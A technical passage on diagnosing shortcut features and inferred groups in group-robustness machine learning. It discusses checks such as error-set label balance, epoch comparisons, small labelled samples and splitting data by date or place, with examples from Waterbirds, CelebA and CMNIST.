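Counting the labels in the error set takes a minute and would have flagged EIIL's groups on MultiNLI. But balanced labels are weak evidence that the groups are good. If a first model learns the shapes in CMNIST, its mistakes are the images with flipped labels, which are also balanced. Looking at the images is more useful because a person who knows the task will notice the wrong labels, though they may miss a shortcut that is hard to see, such as a faint texture left by a scanner.

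**Comparing models stopped at different times can help.** If the error set changes a lot from one epoch to the next, the first model may be learning several features at once, or several shortcuts in turn, as seemed to happen on UrbanCars. A stable error set proves little, because the model that has learned shapes also gets the same flipped labels wrong at every stopping time until it memorises them.

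The engineer can **label a small sample** by marking the suspected shortcut in a few dozen errors and a few dozen correctly classified examples of the same class, then comparing how often it appears in each. SSA similarly uses half of its labelled sample to check its guesses. The number of minority examples limits how precise such checks can be. With 5% of the CelebA validation set labelled, the sample contains eight blond men, four of them in the checking half, so one mistake changes the measured recall for that group by 25 percentage points.

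**A named shortcut can be tested on examples that contradict it.** UNMASK screens for shortcuts this way, and the test also works for images, but it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has named. By the counts in Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds error set, the first model misclassified 37% of landbirds on water as waterbirds, compared with 0.1% of landbirds on land. This is strong evidence that the model relies on the background or something closely tied to it. On training data, the gap in error rates disappears once the network memorises the exceptions, so held-out examples are safer.

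**Splitting the data by date or place and comparing the first model's accuracy on each half** can separate the two accounts in the table of shapes and colours. A first model that follows colour scores 80% and 90% in the two halves if shape is core, and 85% in both if colour is core. With about 225 images from each half, a ten-point gap is three times its standard error. However, accuracy can also change because the photographs got blurrier or the labelling got worse, and the check will miss a shortcut that holds equally well at every recorded date and place.

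Zhou and colleagues suggest a related diagnostic, which measures how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between settings and takes the median over all features. On Waterbirds, the median was 0.22 when the shortcut was strong in every setting, and IRM's worst-group accuracy was 74%. When the shortcut was weaker, the median was 0.42 and the accuracy was 86%. The diagnostic should be computed on recorded settings, not on inferred groups, because groups built from a model's mistakes differ sharply by construction. This happens even when the model has learned the core feature, as in the CMNIST example with 5% of labels flipped.
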